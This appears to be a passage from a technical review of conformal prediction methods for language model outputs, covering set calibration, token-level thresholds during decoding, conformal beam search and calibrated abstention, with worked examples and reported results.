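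Quach and colleagues tested CLM on three tasks, each with its own automatic admission function.

| Task | Model | A text is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | An image encoder with GPT-2 small | A labelling model gives it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters | Its word overlap with a human summary (ROUGE-L) is at least 0.35 |
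| TriviaQA | LLaMA-13B | It matches a listed answer exactly, ignoring case, articles and punctuation |

The guarantee covers only what the admission function accepts. Quach and colleagues prove that if this function is stricter than the standard the user cares about, the calibrated thresholds still meet the target under the user's standard, although the sets may be larger than necessary.

A function that accepts too much is more dangerous. The acceptable X-ray report above puts scarring at the top of the right lung, while the radiologist saw signs of it at the top of both lungs and the base of the left. The 14 labels don't record the side, so the function accepted the report.

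Several later methods accept any answer whose sentence similarity to the reference exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. Such thresholds call for caution because, in Hoche and colleagues' experiment with altered facts, a general-purpose encoder still rated the altered answers as very similar to the originals.

### A guarantee on two levels

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. CLM's guarantee concerns the one calibration set $D$ that the team has:

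$$P\Big(P(\text{the set contains an acceptable text} \mid D) \ge 1 - \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate and $1 - \delta$ is the confidence. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of possible calibration sets lead to thresholds that cover at least 80% of future prompts. The rest may lead to lower coverage, and the team cannot tell whether its own set is one of them.

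In *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024) show that this implies an ordinary average guarantee with an error rate of $\varepsilon + \delta - \varepsilon\delta$, which is 24% in this example. They also note that CLM, despite its name, is not strictly conformal prediction.

### Learn Then Test

Split conformal prediction sorts the calibration scores and picks one of them as the threshold. With three thresholds, there is no single order to sort by. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, had already solved this problem by treating each combination of thresholds as a hypothesis. CLM applies their framework in five steps:

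1. List a finite number of settings, each with its own values of $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$.
2. For each setting, start from the assumption that its true error rate is above $\varepsilon$.
3. Run the setting on $n$ calibration prompts and count the failures $m$, the prompts whose set contains no acceptable text.
4. Calculate the p-value, the chance of seeing $m$ or fewer failures if the true error rate were exactly $\varepsilon$.
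5. Approve the settings whose p-values are low enough, then choose the approved setting with the best balance between small sets and few wasted samples.

The number of failures follows a binomial distribution, so the p-value is

$$p = \sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{n}{j} \varepsilon^j (1-\varepsilon)^{n-j}$$

Suppose a setting fails on 28 of 200 prompts and the target error rate is 20%. A setting with a true error rate of 20% would fail on 40 prompts on average, and the probability that it would fail on 28 or fewer is 0.018, which is the p-value. If this is the only setting tested and $\delta$ is 0.05, the system approves it. The system would still approve it with 30 failures, which give a p-value of 0.043, but not with 31, which give 0.064. Certifying an error rate of 20% with 200 prompts therefore requires an observed rate of 15% or lower.

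Testing many settings also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If 100 settings all had a true error rate just above 20%, about five might pass this way. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of settings. With ten settings, each p-value must be 0.005 or lower, which allows at most 25 failures, so the setting with 28 failures would no longer pass.

Fixed-sequence testing is less wasteful. It orders the settings from most to least likely to meet the target and tests each one at the full 0.05 level until one fails the test. Suppose five settings, in order, have 22, 26, 28, 33 and 29 failures. The first three pass. The fourth has a p-value of 0.12, so testing stops before the fifth, even though its p-value of 0.03 would have been low enough to pass.

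The stopping rule makes it unnecessary to divide $\delta$. The first setting in the sequence whose true error rate is too high has at most a 5% chance of passing, and the procedure reaches later settings only if that one passes. The order must not depend on the prompts used for the tests, so CLM chooses it on a separate part of the calibration data. If no setting passes, the method reports that it cannot guarantee the requested error rate.

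### Results on reports, summaries and trivia

Quach and colleagues repeated each experiment on 100 random splits of the data. In each split, they used 10% of the prompts to order the settings, 20% to test them (about 2,900 questions for TriviaQA) and 70% to measure the results. They kept $\delta$ at 0.05 and varied the target error rate.

The average error did not exceed the target on any of the three tasks. On TriviaQA, stopping by the highest probability or by the sum cut the average set size by more than half compared with stopping by the number of samples. These averages cover the error rates that the method could reach and that a single sample would not already meet.

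Token probabilities only partly explain the smaller sets, because the probability-based versions also discarded near-duplicates, while the version that counted samples kept every text. When Quach and colleagues added duplicate removal to the counting version, its sets became similar in size to those of the probability-based versions. Short trivia answers repeat often, as Fadeeva and colleagues also found.

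Using the probabilities reduced the number of unnecessary samples, which are those drawn after an acceptable text had already appeared. On the two tasks with longer texts, plain counting gave competitive set sizes, but stopping based on the highest probability drew fewer unnecessary samples.

### Selecting sentences that are likely to be right

A set that contains an acceptable report doesn't identify it, and a report with a serious mistake can still contain correct sentences. Quach and colleagues therefore added a second procedure, component selection. It splits every text in the set into sentences, gives each sentence a confidence score and keeps those that score at least $\gamma$.

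Learn Then Test sets $\gamma$ so that, with confidence $1 - \delta$, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of prompts have one or more wrong sentences among those kept. This guarantee and the one for whole texts both hold with confidence at least $1 - 2\delta$, or 90% when $\delta$ is 0.05.

The model's own probability for a sentence is an obvious score, but it depends on everything the model wrote before that sentence. Suppose an X-ray shows an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. The model might give the true sentence "There is fluid in the lungs" a probability of 0.30 after the correct sentence "The heart is enlarged", but only 0.05 after the false sentence "The heart is normal", because a normal heart and fluid in the lungs rarely occur together. An error can also raise the score of a later false sentence, as in the earlier arithmetic example, where a wrong result made the wrong final answer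 almost certain.

Quach and colleagues found that a separate classifier worked better than these probabilities. For the summaries, the classifier was a natural language inference model that judged whether the article supported each individual sentence. With this classifier, the system kept more sentences and covered more of the human summary at the same error rate.

The guarantee doesn't cover how useful the kept sentences are, and keeping none would satisfy it. For the first X-ray above, the procedure mainly kept routine statements, such as one that the bones looked normal, and left out the scarring, and for the second X-ray it kept nothing.

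The sentence-level admission function was also lenient, requiring a ROUGE-L of only 0.4 with some reference sentence. It would accept "There is a pleural effusion" and "There is no pleural effusion" as matches for each other, because they share four of their five words in the same order, which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.8.

### The ceiling set by sampling

A threshold can only select from the texts the model has sampled. If 20 samples contain no acceptable text for 15% of prompts, returning all 20 still fails on those prompts, so the error rate cannot fall below 15%. If the first sample is wrong on 40% of prompts, targets of 40% or higher are of little interest, because returning that sample alone already meets them. The useful target error rates in this case are between 15% and 40%.

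In practice, the lowest achievable target is higher because Learn Then Test requires the observed failure rate to be below the target by some margin. With 200 calibration prompts, a target of 20% allows at most 30 failures, which is the average number at a failure rate of 15%. Even a setting that returns all 20 samples would therefore pass only about half the time. With 2,000 prompts, the same target allows up to 370 failures, or 18.5%, and the same setting would almost certainly pass.

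The ceiling also depends on the admission function. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, measured how often Llama 3.1 8B produced no acceptable answer to a TriviaQA question:

| Similarity to the reference required | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |

At the strictest standard, drawing four times as many samples cut the failures by less than half. Lowering the required similarity from 0.7 to 0.5 cut them by more than 90% with the same model answers. A low failure rate may therefore reflect only a lenient admission function.

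On harder questions, the coverage ceiling can be far below the usual targets. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, drew 50 answers to each question by having the model rephrase it five times and answer each version ten times. For Qwen3-8B, the samples included the reference answer for 81% of test questions from TriviaQA, 53% from PopQA and 37% from SimpleQA. The prediction sets had a coverage target of 90% but reached only these same percentages.

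These sets contained fewer than two distinct answers on average. On SimpleQA, they omitted the right answer almost two-thirds of the time, despite a nominal coverage of 90%. Across all six question sets, the share of questions with a matching sample rose only from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for the larger Qwen3-32B.

### Methods that allow for missing answers

Some methods avoid the ceiling by discarding every calibration question that has no acceptable sample. Suppose this removes 15% of the questions and the method reaches 90% coverage on the rest. Coverage over all questions is then only 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%. The team cannot discard such questions in real use, because it doesn't know the right answers.

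Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, first estimate the highest achievable coverage and then guarantee only targets within it. Their method uses a single threshold, and its guarantee holds on average across calibration sets. If the widest possible sets fail on $m$ of $n$ calibration prompts, the target error rate must be at least $(m+1)/(n+1)$. With 30 failures in 200 prompts, this minimum is 15.4%, compared with about 20% for Learn Then Test at 95% confidence. Learn Then Test has a higher minimum because its guarantee applies to the particular calibration set used.

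In tests with five models, six question sets and 20 samples per question, coverage typically met the target unless the target exceeded the ceiling. More samples raised the ceiling, but by less each time. The confidence score combined TokenSAR with two measures of agreement between the samples. Removing parts of this score changed the size of the sets but had little effect on coverage. Token weighting can therefore help make sets smaller, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

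Hu and colleagues keep every calibration question and separate two kinds of error. Either no sample is acceptable, or the threshold removes all the acceptable ones. If the first happens on 10% of questions and the second on 10% of the rest, the total error rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19%.

To calibrate the threshold, the method scores each reference answer by the share of samples that disagree with it. If every sample for a question disagrees with the reference, the score is 1, the worst possible. If more than 10% of calibration questions score 1 and the target for the second kind of error is 10%, the threshold rises to 1 and the system keeps every sample. The proof also assumes that the scores of reference answers behave like the scores of acceptable samples on new questions.

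A third approach allows for the possibility that the right answer is missing from the set. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) add a label, "everything else", for all the answers that the model did not produce. A set with this label always counts as covering the right answer, so any coverage target can be reached. The aim is to use the label as rarely as possible.

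Their method, CPQ, decides when to use it by estimating the missing mass, the total probability of answers that have not yet appeared. The Good–Turing estimate of this mass is the number of distinct answers seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. If ten samples contain Canberra six times, Sydney twice, and Melbourne and Perth once each, the estimate is 2/10, or 0.20. CPQ also estimates how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass and stops sampling when that reduction is too small.

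Noorani and colleagues added the same label to CLM and gave both methods the same average number of samples. On GSM8K with a coverage target of 95%, CPQ needed the label in 16% of its sets and CLM in 70%. CLM's rules were not designed for such a label, which may explain part of the difference.

Missing mass only measures how likely the model is to give an answer that hasn't been sampled yet. If all ten samples are Sydney, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, even though the right answer is missing. Azizi found that this estimate poorly predicted which questions lacked the reference answer among their 50 samples (AUROC 0.550). When confident mistakes are common, calibration can preserve coverage only by adding the label to more sets, including sets that already contain the right answer.

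### Reducing the number of expert checks

CLM evaluates a fixed number of samples for each calibration prompt, up to 20 in these experiments. This takes little time with an automatic admission function but a lot if a radiologist has to read every report.

Kladny and colleagues' method, SCOPE-Gen, evaluates samples one at a time and stops at the first acceptable one. It has three stages: drawing samples, removing near-duplicates, and removing low-quality texts. Each stage has one threshold, so ordinary conformal prediction can set it using a separate part of the calibration data. If the three stages keep an acceptable text with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, each given that the previous stage succeeded, the overall coverage is their product, about 0.81.

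The table compares the two methods at a coverage target of 70%, with 600 calibration prompts. Kladny and colleagues converted CLM's two-level guarantee to the same average error rate.

| Task | Checks per prompt, CLM | Checks per prompt, SCOPE-Gen | Set size, CLM | Set size, SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Chest X-ray reports | 20.0 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 7.4 |
| News summaries | 20.0 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 3.7 |

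SCOPE-Gen needed far fewer checks than CLM and returned smaller sets. CLM's sets were larger probably in part because its stronger guarantee requires more cautious thresholds. Even SCOPE-Gen's X-ray sets are hard to use, because a doctor would have to read about seven reports for a 70% chance that at least one is acceptable. On this task, calibration failed outright in 20% of SCOPE-Gen's runs and 24% of CLM's.

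### Token-Entropy Conformal Prediction

Xu (2025), in *TECP*, applies split conformal prediction directly to token entropy. The method samples ten answers to each question and gives each answer the score

$$U(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at position $t$. It collects the scores of the correct answers to the calibration questions, sets a threshold in the usual way and keeps every new answer whose score is no higher.

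The score requires white-box access, although Xu describes it as "logit-free" and suitable for black-box models. The formula for $H_t$ uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which the model calculates from its logits. Most white-box scores need less information than this. In the conclusion, Xu calls the method a "white-box framework".

The formula also sums the entropies, although Xu calls the result an average. At an entropy of 0.3 per token, a 4-token answer scores 1.2 and a 20-token answer scores 6.0, so a threshold tends to remove long answers whether or not they are right.

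Xu reports coverage of about 94–100% at a target of 90%, across six models on TriviaQA and CoQA. But these figures exclude every question for which the model produced no correct sample, because the method discards such questions from both the calibration and test data. The method also sets the threshold from all the correct samples pooled together, so a question with ten correct samples counts ten times as much as a question with one. The standard proof requires one score per question, so it does not apply directly.

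The set sizes are a further reason for doubt. At an error rate of 10%, the average set contains between 8.95 and 9.02 of the ten samples for every model on both datasets. At 50% it contains about 5, and at 90% about 1. A random score would give the same sizes, because a threshold that keeps 90% of the correct samples would also keep 90% of the wrong ones. The sizes would also be the same if nearly all the samples were correct, or if Xu had set the threshold using all samples, a variant the paper allows. In each of these cases, the sizes are no evidence that token entropy separates right answers from wrong ones.

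## Conformal thresholds during decoding

A conformal threshold can be applied to a complete text, or used during generation to limit which tokens the model may choose at each step.

Many systems already limit these choices without calibration. Sampling from the full next-token distribution sometimes picks a very unlikely token, which can derail the rest of the text. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, sorts the tokens from most to least likely, keeps just enough of them to reach a total probability of $p$, and samples only from those. With $p = 0.9$ and probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05, it keeps the first four tokens. If the top token has probability 0.93, it keeps only that one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes nucleus sampling as the default in deployed chat systems. Beam search keeps the few most likely partial texts at each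 step instead of sampling.

### Calibrating the nucleus

A setting of $p = 0.9$ seems to imply that the nucleus contains the right next token 90% of the time. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, tested this by treating the vocabulary as the options and the token that actually came next in a text as the right one. They used the APS score, which adds up probabilities from the most likely token down, so the prediction set is a nucleus with the calibrated threshold in place of $p$. For example, if 90% coverage requires a threshold of 0.96, the system samples with $p = 0.96$.

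Ravfogel and colleagues used OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and 245,923 token positions from 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They sorted the positions by the entropy of the model's distribution, divided them into ten equal groups and set a separate threshold for each group.

The OPT models were overconfident. At every coverage level, the threshold had to be higher than the level itself. Overconfidence was worst where entropy was lowest and the models seemed most certain, and it was slightly worse in larger models. Post-training can't be the cause, because OPT models are base models. One weakness was function words such as "of" and "the", where the models put too much probability on a few candidates.

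Calibrating the thresholds hardly changed the quality of the generated text. For the 350-million-parameter model, MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text overall, was 0.933 with calibrated thresholds and 0.920 with ordinary nucleus sampling. BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference text, was 0.840 with calibrated thresholds and 0.843 with nucleus sampling.

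### Weighting calibration tokens by similarity

The conformal theorem requires exchangeable examples, but the tokens in a text depend on one another. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated their calibration with only one token per sentence and got similar results. Their entropy groups still combine unrelated contexts, because a model can be equally uncertain about a surname and a verb.

Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, set a new threshold for every token, using the calibration positions most similar to the current one:

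1. Run the model over reference texts. At each position, store the hidden state and the APS score of the reference token.
2. When the model writes a new text, compare its current hidden state $z$ with the stored ones and find the 100 nearest.
3. Give each neighbour $k$ a weight that falls with distance, $w_k = \exp(-\lVert z - z_k \rVert^2 / \tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how quickly it falls.
4. Calculate the threshold from the weighted scores and sample from the tokens that pass.

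The threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\sum_{k:\, s_k \le q} \tilde{w}_k \ge 1 - \alpha, \qquad \tilde{w}_k = \frac{w_k}{1 + \sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose 60 close neighbours each have weight 0.9 and score 0.70, and 40 distant ones each have weight 0.1 and score 0.99. These weights add up to 58, and the test point adds 1, so the close neighbours account for 54/59 of the total, or 92%, and the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.70. With equal weights they would account for only 60/101, or 59%, and the threshold would be 0.99.

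The 1 in the denominator stands for the new token, so the original weights must add up to at least 9 for a 90% target. If all the neighbours are so far away that their weights add up to less than 9, no threshold is high enough and the system has to keep the whole vocabulary.

The guarantee is weaker than the usual one:

$$P(\text{the set contains the right token}) \ge 1 - \alpha - \sum_k \tilde{w}_k \varepsilon_k$$

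Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the total variation distance between the distributions that calibration example $k$ and the new example come from. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If every distance were 0.2, a 90% target would guarantee only about 70% coverage. No one can calculate these distances for real text. The proof also assumes that the weights don't depend on the data, but here they do, so Ulmer and colleagues rely on experiments to show that coverage stays close to the target.

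The experiments used two M2M100 translation models and two OPT models, with a coverage target of 90%. For the coverage measurements, the models received the correct preceding tokens. Each cell shows coverage, followed by the average share of the vocabulary in the prediction set.

| Task and model | Ordinary nucleus, $p = 0.9$ | Thresholds by entropy group | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, 400M | 92%, 48% | 99.5%, 94% | 83%, 17% |
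| German to English, 1.2B | 83%, 38% | 99.9%, 99% | 89%, 25% |
| Japanese to English, 400M | 93%, 54% | 99.5%, 96% | 85%, 18% |
| Japanese to English, 1.2B | 80%, 42% | 99.98%, 99% | 89%, 30% |
| Web text, OPT 350M | 89%, 5% | 99%, 90% | 94%, 17% |
| Web text, OPT 1.3B | 90%, 5% | 99%, 88% | 95%, 20% |

On translation, the nearest-neighbour method produced much smaller sets than the other two but missed the target in all four cases. On web text, it exceeded the target, but ordinary nucleus sampling came within one percentage point of 90% with sets about a quarter of the size. OPT has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so even a set containing 17% of the vocabulary has about 8,500 candidates.

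Thresholds set by entropy group kept nearly the whole vocabulary, which is surprising for a method calibrated to 90%. Differences in data or implementation may be partly responsible.

Average coverage hides some failures of ordinary nucleus sampling. When Ulmer and colleagues grouped the OPT 1.3B results by set size, coverage in the worst group was 0% with the ordinary nucleus and 83% with nearest neighbours, though a very small group could reach 0% by chance. When they added noise to OPT's input embeddings, the nearest-neighbour sets grew, which kept coverage close to the target, while the ordinary nucleus lost coverage.

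Text quality again barely changed. For German-to-English translation with the smaller model, BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, was 27.65 with nearest neighbours, 27.63 with ordinary nucleus sampling and 28.53 with beam search. Translation used a sampling temperature of 0.1, which turns a twofold difference in probability between two tokens into a 1,024-fold difference, so the model almost always picked its top token, whatever else was in the set.

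### From one token to a whole answer

Even perfect 95% coverage for each token says little about a whole answer. If misses are independent, the chance that all the sets in a 20-token text contain their reference token is

$$0.95^{20} = 0.358$$

Without independence, the only general guarantee is the union bound, which limits the chance of at least one miss to the sum of the separate chances, 20 × 0.05 = 1. The guaranteed joint coverage is therefore zero. Joint coverage can actually be zero while each position has 95% coverage, if every text has exactly one miss and the misses are spread evenly over the 20 positions. At the other extreme, if all the misses fall in the same 5% of texts, joint coverage is 95%.

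The union bound guarantees 90% joint coverage of a 20-token output if the error rate for each token is at most 0.5%. For 200 tokens, the limit is 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 calibration examples per threshold and makes the prediction sets much larger.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the independent-error formula is too pessimistic about language models in general. In the studies they cite, only 5–10% of tokens depend strongly on distant context. They propose separate error rates for $k$ such key tokens and the other $n - k$:

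$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k (1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If a text has two key tokens, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, and no other errors, it is correct 64% of the time, regardless of its length. Arbuzov and colleagues describe the model as a synthesis of earlier findings and have not fitted it to data.

A single conformal threshold for all tokens largely cancels this advantage. Calibration at 95% shrinks the sets until about 5% of tokens fall outside them, however easy the tokens are to predict. A 200-token text therefore averages about ten misses. Joint coverage can be high only if the misses are concentrated in a small share of the texts.

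### Conformal beam search

Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2023), in *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, compared two ways to cover a whole sequence. The first waits until beam search has finished. It takes the calibration questions whose right sequence is in the beam and uses them to set a threshold on sequence probability, adjusted for length. The system then returns the sequences in the beam that pass. With confidence $1 - \delta$,

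$$\text{coverage} \ge (1 - \alpha)\, B_\delta$$

where $B_\delta$ is a lower confidence bound on how often the beam contains the right sequence. If the beam contains it 64% of the time, a 95% threshold gives coverage of about 61%. The beam therefore puts a ceiling on coverage, as sampling does for whole texts.

The second method sets a threshold at every step and keeps all the partial sequences that pass, so the beam grows when the model is uncertain. Each threshold uses only the calibration sequences that passed the earlier ones. Suppose there are 999 calibration sequences, five steps and an error rate of 5% per step. The thresholds remove 50, 47, 45, 42 and 40 sequences, a total of 224, so coverage is 1 − 224/1,000, or 77.6%. For a maximum length of $L$ tokens, the general guarantee is

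$$\text{coverage} \ge (1 - \alpha)^L$$

This has the same form as the calculation for independent errors but doesn't assume independence, because each step's error rate applies to the remaining sequences.

Deutschmann and colleagues tested both methods on tasks where each input has one correct output sequence. A T5 model added two whole numbers, with answers of up to five tokens. A smaller one predicted the product of a chemical reaction, written as a string of up to 50 tokens.

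| Task | Where the threshold applies | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage | Sequences returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Finished beam of 5, at 95% | 0.911 | 0.913 | At most 5 |
| Addition | Each step, at 99% | 0.951 | 0.961 | 10.4 on average |
| Addition | Each step, at 95% | 0.774 | 0.823 | 1.8 on average |
| Reactions | Finished beam of 5, at 95% | 0.602 | 0.608 | At most 5 |
| Reactions | Finished beam of 10, at 95% | 0.658 | 0.663 | At most 10 |
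| Reactions | Each step, at 99.5% | 0.778 | 0.806 | 47 on average |
| Reactions | Each step, at 99% | 0.605 | 0.693 | 4.1 on average |

Measured coverage is only moderately above $(1 - \alpha)^L$, so per-token coverage errors do compound. The gap arises partly because many sequences end before the maximum length.

Step-by-step thresholds can reach higher coverage than a fixed beam allows, but the prediction sets can become large. On reactions, sets with 81% coverage averaged 47 sequences, and a significant fraction contained more than 100. At 69% coverage, the average was only about four. Deutschmann and colleagues recommend the method for accurate models and moderate sequence lengths, and a fixed beam where the growing one would require too much computation.

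### Extensions from 2025 and later

*CoVeR* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid the decline with length. It groups tokens with similar score distributions and gives each group its own threshold at each step, so that rare but valid tokens are less likely to be discarded. It adjusts all the thresholds together until a share $1 - \alpha$ of the calibration texts pass every step.

Chen and colleagues' claim that the resulting coverage doesn't depend on length is true only with unlimited calibration data. Their bound on the error rate adds a margin for every step and group. With 50 steps, one group per step, 1,000 calibration texts and 95% confidence divided equally among the steps, one part of this margin alone comes to 1.2, so the bound guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1. Chen and colleagues report no experiments.

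Large vocabularies cause a different problem, because a set can include thousands of very unlikely tokens. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) used Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, to predict the first token of reference answers. At a 90% coverage target, plain APS sets contained 847 tokens on average. Excluding tokens that never received a noticeable probability on separate examples reduced the average to 142. Also sharpening the distribution with a temperature of 0.1 reduced it to 4.3, with 89.7% coverage.

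Another of their results casts doubt on the last figure. Sharpening without excluding tokens gave coverage of only 76.4%. The conformal theorem holds for any score fixed in advance, so a shortfall this large with 3,000 calibration examples suggests a mistake, such as using a threshold calculated for a different temperature.

*TokenCP*, a master's thesis by Amorim, uses the size of each token's prediction set as a confidence signal, on the assumption that a model with many plausible next tokens is less certain. Amorim tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The best version, which weighted the tokens with TokenSAR, had an average AUROC of 0.619, compared with 0.632 for ordinary TokenSAR and 0.639 for a simple baseline, the highest token entropy in the answer. Set sizes discard detail that the probabilities contain, which may explain why they didn't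 improve ranking.

### Where step-by-step thresholds help

Covering the next token is different from covering a true statement. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Kotla and Kotla obtained a set with "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". The last three reflect uncertainty about wording. A correct answer that used a word outside the set would count as a miss.

It matters more when the set contains the right token but the model picks a wrong one. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the model may pick Sydney from the set {Canberra, Sydney}. The calibration then no longer applies, because it always used correct preceding text and a false sentence has no correct continuation. Calibration text can also contain false statements, so a set that covers the next word of a common misconception can count as a success.

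Step-by-step thresholds are therefore most useful when an answer has one accepted form and few tokens, as in the addition task, because covering the sequence then also covers the answer. They can also help check whether a sampling setting such as $p = 0.9$ means what it appears to mean. Ulmer and colleagues suggest offering human translators a short list of next words, but sets that contain 17–30% of the vocabulary are far too long for this use.

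For models that reason at length, a threshold can determine when to stop reasoning rather than which tokens to cover. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tracks the model's confidence in its current answer and stops the reasoning when that confidence passes an upper threshold. A second, rising threshold stops the reasoning if confidence grows too slowly, which saves computation on problems the model is unlikely to solve. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) takes a similar approach and compares every other stopping rule with a fixed limit on reasoning tokens, certified in the same way.

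Wang and colleagues calibrate the upper threshold on whether the final answer is wrong, so errors don't compound over thousands of tokens. But their error rate measures confident wrong answers as a share of all questions, not just those on which the model stopped because it was confident. If the model stops confidently on 20 of 100 questions and gets 10 of those wrong, the error rate is 10%, although half of its confident answers are wrong.

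## Conformal abstention and the choice of score

A prediction set leaves the final choice to the user. A system can instead give a single answer when its confidence score is high enough and otherwise abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Calibration sets the confidence threshold so that errors stay below a chosen limit.

### Two error rates

The limit can apply to wrong answers as a share of all questions, as in *Conformal Thinking*, or as a share of the answers given. Suppose two systems each receive 1,000 questions:

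| System | Answers given | Wrong answers | Share of all questions | Share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 45 | 4.5% | 5% |
| B | 100 | 50 | 5% | 50% |

Both systems satisfy a limit of 5% wrong answers across all questions, but system B abstains on 90% of questions and half of its answers are wrong. A system that never answers would satisfy any such limit.

### Conformal risk control

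*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) limits wrong answers as a share of all questions. It uses conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits the average of a loss. The loss is 1 if the system answers incorrectly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains.

Let $L_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss on $n$ calibration questions when the system answers only if its confidence is at least $\lambda$. For an error limit $\alpha$, the method chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

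$$\frac{n}{n+1} L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

If the system gives $m$ wrong answers on the calibration questions, the left side is $(m+1)/(n+1)$. The 1 added to $m$ allows for the new answer also being wrong.

With 19 calibration questions and a 10% limit, the rule allows one wrong answer. Suppose the model answers 15 correctly and its four wrong answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The threshold must be just above 0.80. An error on a new question requires a wrong answer with confidence above 0.80. That answer would be one of the two most confident wrong answers among all 20 questions. If the questions are exchangeable, the chance of this is at most 2/20, or 10%.

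As in split conformal prediction, the limit holds on average over calibration sets. A 5% limit requires at least 19 calibration questions. With only 10 or 15, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' system correctly abstained on every question. With 10 calibration questions, a simpler rule without the extra 1 answered as many as 7.9% of the test questions incorrectly.

They also tested versions designed to meet the limit for 95% of calibration sets, but some results do not fit the formulas. With 10 calibration questions, one formula gives an upper bound of 34% on the error rate even if no answer is wrong, so under a 10% limit the system should never answer. In the reported results, it answered 99.6% of the questions and was wrong on about 12%.

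### Abstention with three different scores

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a Gemini Pro model to answer questions from TriviaQA and Temporal Sequences, a dataset about when a person could have visited a place given their schedule. Many of the Temporal Sequences answers were long. They compared three confidence scores for the model's greedy answer:

- The log-probability of the answer.
- The match count, which is how many of ten sampled answers the model judges similar to it.
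- The expected match count, for which the model sees all ten samples in one prompt and states how many match. The score is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their token probabilities. Probabilities of 0.7 for "8" and 0.3 for "9" give 8.3.

The table shows results for conformal risk control with the largest calibration sets, 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA. The last column is the error rate divided by the share of questions answered.

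| Questions and limit | Score | Abstentions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 61.4% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 40.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 33.1% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 54.4% | 6.2% | 13.6% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 100% | 0% | – |
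| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20.5% |

All three scores met the limits, but they differed greatly in how often the system answered. On Temporal Sequences, the log-probability led to almost twice as many abstentions as the expected match count. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues attribute this to long answers, for which log-probability is a weaker sign of correctness. The log-probability's automatic penalty on length cannot be the whole explanation, because the length-normalised version never did better in their tests. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the log-probability led to more answers than the match counts at the 10% limit but did slightly worse at the 20% limit.

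The match count failed completely on TriviaQA at 10% because it can only take whole numbers from 0 to 10. Even a threshold of 10 left too many wrong answers, and the only stricter option was to abstain on everything. So on roughly a tenth of the questions or more, the model gave a wrong answer that all ten samples matched.

The errors on Temporal Sequences may also be higher than the table shows. The model itself graded the answers by rating their similarity to the reference, and the researchers used 100 hand-checked answers to set the rating an answer needed to count as correct. This method guarantees only that the true error rate is, on average, at most five percentage points above the measured one, so a measured error of 3.5% could be a true error of up to 8.5%.

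### Limiting errors among the answers given

Conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases as the threshold becomes stricter, but the error rate among the answers a system gives can increase. Suppose a wrong answer has confidence 0.9 and two right ones have 0.8 and 0.7. The error rate is 33% if the system gives all three answers, 50% with a threshold of 0.75, and 100% with a threshold of 0.85.

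Learn Then Test, the framework behind CLM, does not require this property. For each candidate threshold, a team can take the calibration questions that the system would answer at that threshold and apply the same test to the errors among them.

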